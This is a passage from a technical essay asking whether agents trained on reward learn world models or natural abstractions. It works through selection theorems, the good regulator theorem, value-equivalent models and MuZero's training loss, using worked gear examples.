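Yudkowsky's distinction between prediction and action roughly matches the weak premise. Pressure to predict observations pushes an agent towards natural latents, while pressure to act well pushes it towards whatever distinguishes good actions from bad ones. But the derivation supports only part of his view. It allows the agent to forget W, but what the agent stores instead is not alien, since anyone who looks at sensor A can see whether the metal is hot. A layer that keeps only expected return is a harder case. It might group situations that have nothing in common except an expected return of 0.81, and the grouping would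 look arbitrary to anyone who didn't know the reward. Someone who did know the reward could make sense of it in principle, but the explanation might be long, which is the kind of failure that worries Wentworth.

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, disputed the part about human values. He agreed that values depend on what goes on inside people, but argued that behaviour does too, and that treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict what they will do. An AI that has to predict people should therefore represent their values fairly explicitly, though he saw little reason to expect it to share them. His argument, like the others, starts from prediction, but an agent trained on reward alone has an incentive to predict people only to the extent that its reward depends on what they do.

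## When pursuing many goals requires a model of the world

Wentworth's board game suggests that an agent facing varied enough goals has to learn about its world, even if nobody trains it to predict anything. Several theorems, of a kind alignment researchers call selection theorems, are attempts to make this idea precise. A selection theorem assumes that training or evolution has selected a system for performing well, and derives what the system must then contain.

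### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator chooses a response R to the state S of some system, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. Conant and Ashby count the regulator as successful if it minimizes the entropy H(Z), which means the outcome varies as little as possible.

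Suppose the regulator sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂ in the same state. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. A successful regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. Several responses may lead to that outcome, but the simplest regulator always uses the same one, so its response is a function of the state, R = f(S). Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

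The function can be constant, however. A controller that jams Wentworth's gear responds the same way in every state and keeps the speed at zero, so by this definition it is a perfect regulator and a model of the gearbox. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the state directly and therefore doesn't need to reconstruct it. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main theorem correct but trivial. Harwood (2024), in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, notes that people still dispute whether the original paper shows what its title claims.

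Researchers in artificial life have also built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having a model, which preserves some of the original intuition. But the theorem is about how an observer can describe the agent, and it puts little constraint on what is inside the agent.

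### Storing information before the task is known

Wentworth proposed a repair in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His regulator sees only some evidence X about the state S and tries to maximise expected utility. The posterior P(S|X) gives the probabilities of the possible states given that evidence. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same posterior, the regulator faces the same decision problem in both cases, and the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this version to allow randomness in the outcome. The regulator still doesn't have to calculate a posterior, only to behave as if it did.

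Wentworth adds a delay to get a claim about the regulator's internals. The regulator sees X and stores information M in memory before it receives Y, which determines the task. It must then act on M and Y alone. The tasks must be varied enough that, for any two values of X with different posteriors, at least one task has different best actions. M must then distinguish the two values, because otherwise the regulator would act identically after both. If M also holds no more information than the regulator needs, it won't distinguish values of X with the same posterior, so M corresponds one-to-one with the posterior.

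Suppose that a blurry reading of the gear leaves the regulator either 70% or 90% sure that it is turning clockwise. If the only possible task is to guess the direction, the best guess is "clockwise" in both cases, so the memory doesn't need to distinguish them. Now suppose the task is to choose between a sure payment of y and a bet that pays 1 if the gear is turning clockwise. When y is 0.8, the regulator should take the payment at 70% and the bet at 90%, so it has to remember which reading it got. If y could be any number between 0 and 1, then for any two different probabilities there is some y at which the best choice differs, so the memory has to keep the exact probability.

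A variety of goals like this can justify the premise about prediction that reward alone didn't. If M preserves the posterior, it mediates between the evidence and the state, just as a good predictor's memory mediates between past and future, so it determines every redund of the two. The earlier agent could forget the natural latent between two sensors because it knew which question it would be asked.

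The guarantee covers only the S that the tasks depend on. If every bet concerns the gear's direction, the regulator doesn't have to store the gear's temperature. Like the theorems about natural latents, this one doesn't specify an encoding, so M could store the posterior in any code.

### Agents that adapt to changed environments

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) vary the environment instead of the task. Their agent makes a single decision with a fixed utility function, but someone may first intervene on the environment, for example by setting a variable to a chosen value. The agent knows which intervention took place.

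To cope with interventions, an agent needs to know more than correlations. A thermometer's reading rises and falls with the temperature of the gear. If someone heats the gear, the reading is still good evidence of its temperature, but if someone jams the thermometer at 50 degrees, it isn't. An agent that handles both cases correctly must have information about which variable causes which.

The proof recovers this information by mixing interventions and finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the gear is hot 80% of the time, and the agent earns 1 for running a fan when it is hot or leaving the fan off when it is cold. With probability λ, someone cools the gear beforehand. The chance that it is hot is then 0.8(1 − λ), which falls to one half at λ = 0.375. An optimal agent that knows λ but can't see the temperature runs the fan when λ is below 0.375 and leaves it off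 when λ is above 0.375. An observer who sees only this switching point can calculate that the gear is hot 80% of the time when left alone.

Except in rare, finely tuned environments, the optimal decisions under all such mixtures determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects utility. If the agent's expected utility is up to δ below the optimum, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the recovered graph may miss weak causal links.

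The theorem covers only variables that affect the agent's utility, and the agent can still ignore the rest, which seriously limits what the theorem implies for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The theorem also excludes decisions that influence utility by changing the environment, as most actions in reinforcement learning do. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending the result to sequential decisions of this kind.

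### Reading transition probabilities off a policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with sequential decisions directly. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can reach any state from any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′|s,a). A world model is an estimate of these transition probabilities.

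The agent receives a goal as input, with no reward function, and chooses its actions deterministically. The simplest goals are conditions on the state and action that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals arrange these conditions in a sequence or offer a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the length of its longest sequence.

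The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is called the failure rate. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 54% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent achieves 60% of the time.

Suppose an investigator wants to know the probability that a push takes the gear from low speed to high speed, and that the true value is 0.7. The investigator gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

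- press button A first, then push the gear from low speed ten times, with at most k pushes taking it to high speed;
- press button B first, then push the gear from low speed ten times, with more than k pushes taking it to high speed.

The agent can't influence how many pushes work, so its best option is to pick the more likely alternative, and its first button press shows which one it picked. For k = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35, so an optimal agent presses B. For k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it presses A. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of 7/10. Ten pushes can only give estimates in steps of a tenth, so a true probability of 0.73 would have produced the same switch. Goals with more pushes give finer estimates.

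A less competent agent blurs the switch. With δ = 0.5, it may choose an alternative that is only half as likely as the other, so it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8. In general, the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because each push adds two conditions to the initial button press. For P = 0.7, the bound gives these maximum errors:

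| Goal depth n | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

So even an agent with a failure rate of 90% must contain fairly accurate probabilities if its goals are long enough. But the bound limits the absolute error, so an agent can satisfy it while knowing almost nothing about a transition that happens one time in a thousand.

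The result does not hold for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action, its policy gives no bound on any single transition probability. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. For example, if every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so we can't infer them from the agent's choices.

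An experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With the longest goals tried, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the procedure seems to tolerate uneven competence.

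But these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to work out its answers. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model already known to be there, but not whether model-free training on many goals would produce one.

### Agents that cannot see the whole state

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent sees only part of the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their theorem to this case and to agents that act randomly. For random agents, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between buttons A and B can always achieve half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing about its environment.

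Surprisingly, the theorem holds even if the agent observes nothing, because the goals have no deadline. An agent that acts at random will eventually push the gear from low speed ten times, and it can't influence the results of those pushes. The only decision that requires knowledge is which button to press first. The agent must contain the transition probability, but it never has to know what state it is in or whether it has succeeded.

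Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The result also depends on defining the goals in terms of hidden states. If the goals are defined only in terms of observations and every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so the agent needn't encode them. Whether an agent has to learn about hidden variables therefore depends partly on whether its goals refer to them. A game score computed from a simulator's full state may refer to them, while a reward computed from the agent's camera image does so only indirectly.

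The same paper shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that act deterministically. A goal might let the agent choose between r successful pushes in a row and m unsuccessful ones. The agent's choice then shows whether p^r is larger than (1−p)^m, where p is the probability that a push succeeds, and varying r and m narrows the estimate of p. The error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the original 1/√n.

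In all these results, the agent receives its goal, or information about the intervention, as an explicit input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* drops this assumption. Its agent has only its own history, so anything it knows about its current environment must be in its memory. This setup is closer to Wentworth's version and to the situation of most agents outside a laboratory.

### One reward or many goals

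Much of reinforcement learning uses a single reward function. A controller trained only to hold the gear at 100 revolutions per minute doesn't take goals as input, so nobody can ask it to choose between buttons A and B. The theorems give no reason to think it has a world model, though they don't rule one out.

A long task creates some variety of goals by itself. An agent rewarded only for escaping from a maze may have to find a key, remember where the door was and avoid a guard, and each of these is a small goal. But these goals all serve one reward, and together they may not cover the rest of the maze.

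The number of goals is also a poor measure of variety, because variety here depends on whether the goals distinguish between the ways the world might be. If heat doesn't affect how the gear responds, an agent can pursue a thousand different target speeds without knowing anything about temperature. But a series of bets about temperature alone would require the agent to know exactly how probable each temperature is.

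The proof by Richens and colleagues uses goals designed to reveal an agent's predictions. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, and the procedure needs a separate series of goals for each. One such goal is to make a particular transition happen at most seven times in ten, which hardly anyone would want from a robot. Pursuing this goal is close to answering a prediction question, with success depending on the answer, and the same is true of the bets in the example of Wentworth's theorem. The theorems therefore seem to establish mainly that a sufficiently varied set of goals includes prediction, which is weaker than showing that pursuing ordinary goals leads to a world model.

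A defender could reply that ordinary goals also require an agent to compare probabilities, as when the maintenance robot compares its chance of completing the repair with its chance of finding an engineer. Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of tasks would probably be enough for their result, and they propose looking for simple ones. That seems plausible, but nobody has shown that the tasks people actually train agents on are enough. Experiments on trained agents have led researchers to a similar idea, called the diversity hypothesis.

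Adapting to varied environments also requires different knowledge from pursuing varied goals. Suppose the gear's temperature and the thermometer reading change in the same time step. An agent can plan for any goal using the probabilities of the two changing together, without knowing which causes the other. But it needs to know this if it also has to cope with a jammed thermometer. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Two agents could therefore be equally good at a full range of goals and still differ in what they know about causes.

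### From a transition model to an abstraction

Richens and colleagues' procedure uses only the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't show how the network encodes the information or whether the network uses it to plan. The procedure would also work on a table that lists the right first button for every goal in the procedure, because the point where the answers switch gives the probability.

No agent could store such a table for every possible goal, since the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes. An agent competent at all of them presumably computes its answers from something more compact. This is a good reason to expect some kind of model inside a very general agent, but the model might still use variables that no person would recognise.

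What the theorem implies also depends on how the states are defined. If a state lists the velocity of every atom in the gear, an agent competent at every goal must know how each velocity changes, which is the detail an abstraction is supposed to leave out. Such an agent would be a counterexample to the subset claim. If the states are combinations of speed and temperature, whoever described the environment has already chosen the abstraction. The theorem doesn't turn a detailed description into a short one. It tolerates some error, so the agent can overlook rare transitions, but that isn't the same as treating several states as one.

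*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous and that such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Many learned models keep only information relevant to the agent's decisions. What is relevant depends on the agent's goals, so what a model keeps depends on how varied those goals are.

Wentworth's version comes closer to producing an abstraction, because it requires the memory to be as small as possible. Suppose a regulator measures the atoms in one patch of the gear and later faces varied tasks that all concern a distant part of the gearbox. The smallest sufficient memory keeps the information from the measurements about the speed of rotation and discards the atoms' jitter. An agent trained purely on reward would therefore have learned the natural abstraction, provided that its tasks were varied enough and that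 training favoured the smallest memory.

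## Value equivalence: models that are correct only about reward

An agent with a single fixed reward can ignore far more of its world than an agent that must prepare for varied tasks. Reinforcement-learning researchers have studied how much more, mostly because smaller problems are faster to learn. They have asked which states an agent can safely treat as the same and which errors in a model of the environment are harmless.

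### Five ways to merge states

A state abstraction is a function φ from states to abstract states, and it merges s₁ and s₂ if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂). *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) classifies these functions by what they preserve. Most of its categories use action values. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following policy π, and Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking a in s and then acting optimally.

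The hiker whom Ho and colleagues describe, trying to get back to camp, could use any of the five. Each row of this table allows the hiker to forget everything in the rows above it as well:

| What the abstraction preserves | What the hiker may forget |
|---|---|
| Rewards, and transitions between abstract states | The colour of the trees |
| Action values under every policy | Whether a return comes from a small reward now or a larger one later |
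| Action values under the best policy | How costly a later mistake would be |
| The best action and its value | How costly a mistake would be right now |
| The best action only | How far away the camp is |

The strictest kind of abstraction merges two states only if every action earns the same expected reward in both and leads to each abstract state with the same probability. It preserves much less than a natural latent might contain, although it is often described as preserving the model. For example, a hiker can forget the colour of the trees, even if it is visible from everywhere in the forest, because it affects neither the reward nor anything that later affects the reward.

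The second row is less obvious. With a discount factor of 0.9, a place that gives a reward of 0.9 immediately has the same value as a place that gives a reward of 1 a step later. If the hiker's actions make no difference in either place, an abstraction that preserves only action values can merge the two, although their rewards differ in size and timing.

A follow-up by Walsh, Li and Littman, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, gives an example with four variables: two coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. The agent can move, raise the colour or raise the counter. Raising the colour never helps, and the penalty grows with the colour's current value. The abstraction that preserves optimal action values drops only the counter. It keeps the colour along with X and Y because the colour determines how large that penalty is. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and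 its value keeps just X and Y, and one that preserves only the best action keeps just X.

According to Walsh and colleagues, an agent that plans with any of the first four kinds of abstraction still finds an optimal policy. But an abstraction that preserves only the best action can mislead a planning agent, even though it keeps enough information to follow an optimal policy that is already known. For example, the hiker might merge two clearings, one three steps from camp and the other ten, because walking east is best from both. The two clearings then get the same value, so the hiker can no longer tell which is worth walking to.

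### The Bellman update

An agent can also leave the states alone and use a simplified or even false model of how they change. To decide whether such a model is good enough, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from how agents usually plan. They start with a guess v at the value of each state and improve it with the Bellman update:

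T_π v(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · [ r(s,a) + γ · Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) · v(s′) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, r(s,a) is the expected reward for doing so, p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and γ is the discount factor. The update replaces the guess for the value of s with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected guess for the next state. Repeating the update brings any initial guess closer and closer to V^π, the policy's true value function.

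A model supplies a reward function r and transition probabilities p. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if they give the same Bellman update for every policy in Π and every function in 𝒱. An agent that plans only with those policies and functions gets the same results from either model.

### A false model that plans perfectly

The following example is a small Markov decision process, an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A gear is either slow or fast and either cold or hot, which makes four states. At each step, a controller pushes the gear or waits. It earns a reward of 1 if the gear is fast and 0 if the gear is slow. The gear is fast at the next step with probability 0.8 after a push and 0.2 after a wait. Its temperature stays the same with probability 0.9, whatever the controller does. The discount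 factor is 0.9.

Always pushing is the best policy. Under it, a fast gear has value 8.2 and a slow gear 7.2, whatever the temperature. The Bellman update leaves these numbers unchanged, as it should. For a slow gear, it gives

0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 8.2 + 0.2 × 7.2) = 7.2.

Now suppose a model is right about speed but flips the temperature at every step. A hot gear really stays hot nine times in ten, but in this model it never does. The model still gives 7.2, because hot and cold gears of the same speed have the same value, so it doesn't matter how the probability is divided between them. It also gives the right answer for any other function that depends only on speed. If the controller starts with a guess of zero everywhere and repeatedly updates it using the best available action, it never produces a function that depends on temperature. It therefore finds the optimal policy even though its model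 is badly wrong about temperature, which is half of what its sensors show.

A model trained for accurate prediction can do worse. Suppose the controller has room to learn only one of two regularities, how its actions affect speed or how temperature persists, and it learns from data in which it pushed or waited at random. Knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next speed by 0.28 bits, while knowing the current temperature reduces uncertainty about the next temperature by 0.53 bits. The most accurate predictor therefore learns about temperature, and a controller that relies on it has no reason to push. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, the model that predicts transitions best may not be value equivalent, even when a value-equivalent model is available.

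They also tested this in several environments, including a grid of four rooms and the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart. They collected data with random actions and compared limited-capacity models trained for value equivalence with ones trained to predict transitions. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was tightly limited. This fits the gear example, though the tasks were small.

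### How the choice of functions narrows the class

Each policy or function added to the two sets is another condition that a model must satisfy, so the class of equivalent models can shrink but never grow. For example, adding the function v that is 1 for a hot gear and 0 for a cold one excludes the false temperature model. For a slow, hot gear, the true update is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the false model gives 0.

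Adding a function to the set doesn't always rule out more models. If the new function is a weighted sum of functions already in the set, any model that passes the earlier tests also passes the new one. Something similar is true of policies. For the gear, two policies are enough, always push and always wait, because together they test both actions in every state.

We can count how much freedom is left. There are eight combinations of state and action, and each has a probability distribution over four next states, which takes three numbers to specify. A model of the transitions therefore has 24 free numbers. If the rewards are known and the set of policies contains the two above, the count falls as follows:

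| Functions the model has to update correctly | Free numbers left |
|---|---|
| Constants only | 24 |
| Also "the gear is fast" | 16 |
| Also "the gear is hot" | 8 |
| Also "the gear is both fast and hot" | 0 |

Constant functions don't constrain the model, because the probabilities in every distribution add up to one. The second row is enough for a controller that needs only speed, and it leaves two thirds of the model unconstrained. At the last row, only the true model is left, because every function of the four states is a weighted sum of the four functions in the table. In general, with finitely many states and actions, only the true model is left once the policies cover every action in every state and there are as many linearly independent functions as states. If the agent's architecture can't represent the true model, no model is left.

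### Proper value equivalence

Most functions of the state are never needed for planning. When reward depends on speed, for example, no policy has "the gear is hot" as its value function. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), the test applies the Bellman update k times instead of once. As k grows, every starting function converges to the value function of the policy, so the choice of functions stops mattering. In the limit, a model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies Π if it gives each of them its true value in every state:

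Ṽ^π = V^π for every π in Π.

A model suffices for optimal planning if it is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in a given state. Such a model ranks all these policies correctly, and at least one of them is always optimal, so the best policy according to the model is also best in reality. Grimm and colleagues argue that without further information about the environment, no policy can safely be left out. If the omitted policy were the only optimal one, the model could undervalue it and the agent would choose another.

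Unlike the original class, this one can contain many models even when the test covers every policy. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and a machine gives no reward now, gives a reward of 1 at the next step and then stops for good, whatever the controller does. A model in which the machine gives a reward of 0.9 immediately and then stops assigns every policy the right value. But the model is wrong about both the reward and the next state, and a single Bellman update with a suitable function would reveal the error.

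Grimm and colleagues show that a model can assign any behaviour to a variable, such as the background of an image, if the variable doesn't affect the value of any policy in Π. This is a strong condition, because a policy can respond to a variable that has nothing to do with reward. Suppose the controller pushes the gear only when the gear is hot. A slow, hot gear then has a true value of about 5.5, because it will probably stay hot and the controller will keep pushing. The false model gives about 4.6. It therefore fails the test when Π contains all deterministic policies, even though planning with it produces the best policy. It passes when Π contains only the four deterministic policies that depend on speed alone, which include the best one.

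The class is therefore sufficient for optimal planning but not necessary. A designer who knows that temperature is irrelevant can exclude the policies that respond to it. Otherwise the designer has to include them, and the model must then be accurate about temperature. So training for value doesn't always make a model leave out everything irrelevant, because what it can leave out depends on which policies it has to evaluate.

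An agent can plan well for one reward with many different models, because a value adds up everything that happens after a state into a single number. Different futures can have the same total, and the agent only needs to compare totals. More rewards would reveal more of the differences. Suppose one reward is for a fast gear, another for a hot gear and a third for a gear that is both. If the controller had to predict its return correctly for each reward under each of the two constant policies, only the true transition model would be possible. This is a small version of the earlier result that competence at enough goals requires a world model.

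### What an agent with limited capacity should learn

The true model belongs to every value-equivalent class, so value equivalence never requires an agent to discard information. An agent with limited capacity might have to discard some anyway, and might be unable to represent any exactly equivalent model. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) treats the choice of model as lossy compression, like choosing which details of a photograph to drop to make the file smaller.

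Their agent is uncertain about the true environment M and aims to learn a simplified version M̃. The distortion d(M, M̃) is the largest squared difference between the Bellman updates of the two, over all the states, policies and functions under consideration. The rate is the least information about M that M̃ must carry to keep the expected distortion at or below some tolerance D:

R(D) = min I(M; M̃), subject to E[d(M, M̃)] ≤ D.

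At D = 0, this is the smallest model, in bits, that is exactly value-equivalent. A designer can set the tolerance and find how many bits are needed, or fix the number of bits and find the least distorted model that fits.

Suppose the controller knows everything about its gear except which of two buttons pushes it and whether its temperature persists or flips. The four combinations are equally likely, so learning the whole environment takes two bits. If the distortion covers all deterministic policies and their value functions, the controller still needs both bits, because some of those policies respond to temperature. Arumugam and Van Roy also consider a distortion that compares only the optimal action values Q*, for which one bit is enough. They prove that in this case, with no distortion allowed, the compressed model carries no information about the environment beyond what Q* already contains.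 The model still includes a rule for the temperature, but that rule is no more accurate than a guess.

In their example, the environment consists of many smaller ones running side by side, and the nth gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. An agent that tries to identify the whole environment will spend time on parts that give almost no reward. With the compressed objective, the agent favours the early parts and ignores the rest. The right cutoff is not obvious, because the small rewards add up. With a million parts, the first thousand account for only about half of the maximum total reward.

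The resulting algorithm repeats a cycle in each episode. It works out the best compression of its current beliefs, samples a possible environment from those beliefs, compresses the sample, follows the optimal policy for the compressed version and updates its beliefs. Over K episodes of H steps each, the total expected reward it loses compared with an optimal agent is at most

√(Γ·K·R(D)) + 2·K·H·√D.

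Γ limits how much reward the agent gives up for each bit it learns. The first term is the reward lost while learning, and its average per episode shrinks over time. The second is the reward lost because the model is simplified, which does not shrink. With rewards between 0 and 1, ten steps per episode and D = 0.0001, this second loss is at most 0.2 per episode out of a possible 10.

The result assumes that some fixed Γ works for every episode, which Arumugam and Van Roy do not prove. Their shorter paper, *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also leaves open how to implement the algorithm. The theory therefore describes what an ideal limited agent should learn, and ordinary neural network training may find something quite different. Under the theory, a limited agent first drops the information whose loss reduces its reward least, however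 much that information would have helped it predict its observations.

### Relative to observations or relative to reward

Natural latents and value-equivalent models both discard detail, and both depend on a choice. A natural latent keeps what the chosen observables share, while a value-equivalent model has to be right about whatever affects the chosen reward, policies and functions.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, compare three kinds of summary that an agent might make of its past, which helps to connect the two ideas:

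- An observation-predictive summary predicts the next reward and the next observation, and the agent can update it from each new observation.
- A self-predictive summary predicts the next reward and its own next value.
- A summary that preserves Q* only has to determine the optimal action values.

Any summary that meets one of these conditions provably meets the ones below it, but not necessarily the ones above. An observation-predictive summary is a mediator between past and future observations, so it contains any natural latent between them, including the gear's temperature. A self-predictive summary can consist of speed alone, because speed determines the current reward and the controller's action determines the probability of each possible next speed.

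When an agent is trained with an auxiliary loss to predict its own summary of the state, a summary that never changes predicts itself perfectly, just as a single label for every state does. The reward prevents this collapse, but it only forces the summary to keep what affects reward. Ni and colleagues place about a dozen published methods in this category, and none of them would have to learn the gear's temperature.

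The definition of a natural latent determines exactly when the two kinds of summary coincide. Suppose Λ is an exact natural latent between an agent's past and future observations, whatever the agent does next, and the agent's actions and future observations determine its rewards. The past then affects expected return only through Λ, so the optimal action values are a function of Λ. The reward-relative summary therefore can't contain more information than Λ, and it contains just as much if every two distinct values of Λ give a different optimal value to at least one action.

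Suppose a machine has a light or heavy load and is either hot or cold. Neither property changes, and every sensor reading shows both, so the natural latent between earlier and later readings is the pair. A controller chooses once between a high and a low setting. It gets a reward of 1 for choosing high under a light load or low under a heavy one, and 0 otherwise. The action values depend only on the load, so the reward-relative summary is coarser than the natural latent. If the controller can also choose a fan, which gives a reward of 0.5 when the machine is hot and 0 when it is cold, all four combinations of load and temperature have different action values, and the reward-relative summary matches the natural latent. But the fan is never the best choice, so a summary that preserves only the best action and its value can still leave out temperature.

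If the reward depends on something that future observations don't reveal, the reward-relative summary can contain information that the natural latent lacks, as it did for the agent that had to remember the temperature near one of two sensors.

Models that are correct only about reward still converge in one respect. All agents whose models give the right optimal action values, Q*, for the same environment and reward can compute Q* by planning, so they share this information however much their models otherwise differ. For a fixed reward, Q* has much the same role as a natural latent has for fixed observables, because every adequate model determines it and the most compressed one contains nothing more. Agents with different rewards have no such guarantee. For example, if one controller is rewarded for making a gear spin fast and another for making it hot, both could plan perfectly with models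 that agree on nothing about how the gear behaves.

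## What MuZero's learned model contains

The theory of value equivalence describes what a planning agent could leave out of its model. A trained network may keep some of that information anyway, or fail to learn something it needs. MuZero, a game-playing agent that DeepMind introduced in 2019, is a useful test case because it learns a model for planning without having to predict observations.

### Three networks and a search

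MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with a perfect simulator of Go, chess or shogi. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with three neural networks that train together:

- The representation network turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is just an array of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t).
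- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state: r^k, s^k = g(s^{k−1}, a^k).
- The prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value: p^k, v^k = f(s^k).

To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible action sequences from the current hidden state. In each simulation, it follows a path down the tree, favouring actions with a high estimated value, high probability under the policy network and few previous visits. At the end of the path, it uses the dynamics network to add one new hidden state, estimates that state's value, and updates the average values along the path. After 800 simulations in a board game or 50 in an Atari game, it picks a move according to how often the search tried each one.

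For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the observations up to time t, and applies the dynamics network K = 5 times using the actions it really took. It sees no later observations while doing this. The loss is

l_t(θ) = Σ_{k=0}^{K} [ l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(π_{t+k}, p^k) ] + c‖θ‖².

Here u is the real reward, z is the final result of a board game or an estimate of the return in Atari, and π is how often the search tried each move. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. Every target is a reward or comes from a search for reward, and no term compares a hidden state with the screen or the board.

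MuZero set a new record across 57 Atari games and slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go. In Go, it played as well with its learned model as with a perfect simulator, even when it searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to a less accurate model.

### From the loss to value equivalence

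A properly value-equivalent model gives a policy π its true value function V^π. If T̃ is the Bellman update computed with the model, applying it K times to V^π should therefore change nothing, and any change measures the model's error. Grimm and colleagues prove that a simplified MuZero loss limits this error:

E[ (V^π − T̃^K V^π)² ] ≤ C · E[loss].

The simplified loss uses squared errors, leaves out the policy term, and treats the search's value estimate as equal to the value network's.

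The proof has two parts. First, a low loss means that the model's expected rewards and values are close to the real ones. This is because the loss compares predictions with individual sampled rewards and returns, and an average squared error is never smaller than the squared error of the averages. Second, the model's error on V^π is at most a weighted sum of the value network's error and the mismatch between model and environment, both of which the loss penalises. This second part assumes that the value network's worst error is at most a fixed multiple of its typical error.

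The guarantee is weak unless the loss is tiny. With a discount factor of 0.997, five-step returns and K = 5, the constant C in the proof is at least 18,000, so an average loss of 0.01 guarantees only that the mean squared error is below about 180. In a noisy environment, even a perfect model has a positive loss because individual returns vary around their average.

The bound also covers only the policy that generated the data, whereas the guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing the agent's past policies and training the model to predict their values too. This slightly improved the median Atari score.

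Even a model that gives the right value for every policy can be wrong about how the environment works. In a four-room grid, Grimm and colleagues found such a model that allowed many diagonal moves the real grid forbids. The errors balanced out, so the values were still correct.

### When the loss prefers a wrong model

A loss is calibrated if minimising it leads to a correct model when the agent can represent one. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show that the MuZero loss is calibrated for deterministic models, which always predict the same next state for a given state and action, but not for stochastic models, which draw the next state at random.

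In the earlier gear example, a push makes the gear fast with probability 0.8, and a fast gear is worth 8.2 and a slow one 7.2. Training draws a next state from the model and squares the difference between its value and the value of the state that actually followed. This gives 1 if the two states have different speeds and 0 if they match, so the expected loss is the probability that the speeds differ. That probability is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 with the correct model, but only 0.2 with a model in which a push always works. The overconfident model therefore has the lower expected loss, although it puts the expected value after a push at 8.2 when the true figure is 8.0.

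In general, the loss adds the variance of the model's predicted values to the error one wants to minimise. Voelcker and colleagues correct for this by drawing several samples from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it. In the gear example, the correct model then has a loss of 0.16, and the overconfident one still has a loss of 0.2.

MuZero uses the same loss to train its value network, which causes a second problem. The loss sometimes compares a sampled fast gear with a real slow one, which pulls their values together. Even with a perfect stochastic model, the one-step-ahead part of the loss is lowest when both speeds have the value 8.0. *λ-models* (2023) had already identified this kind of bias in MuZero's joint training. Subtracting the variance doesn't guarantee correct values for individual states, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the value function separately.

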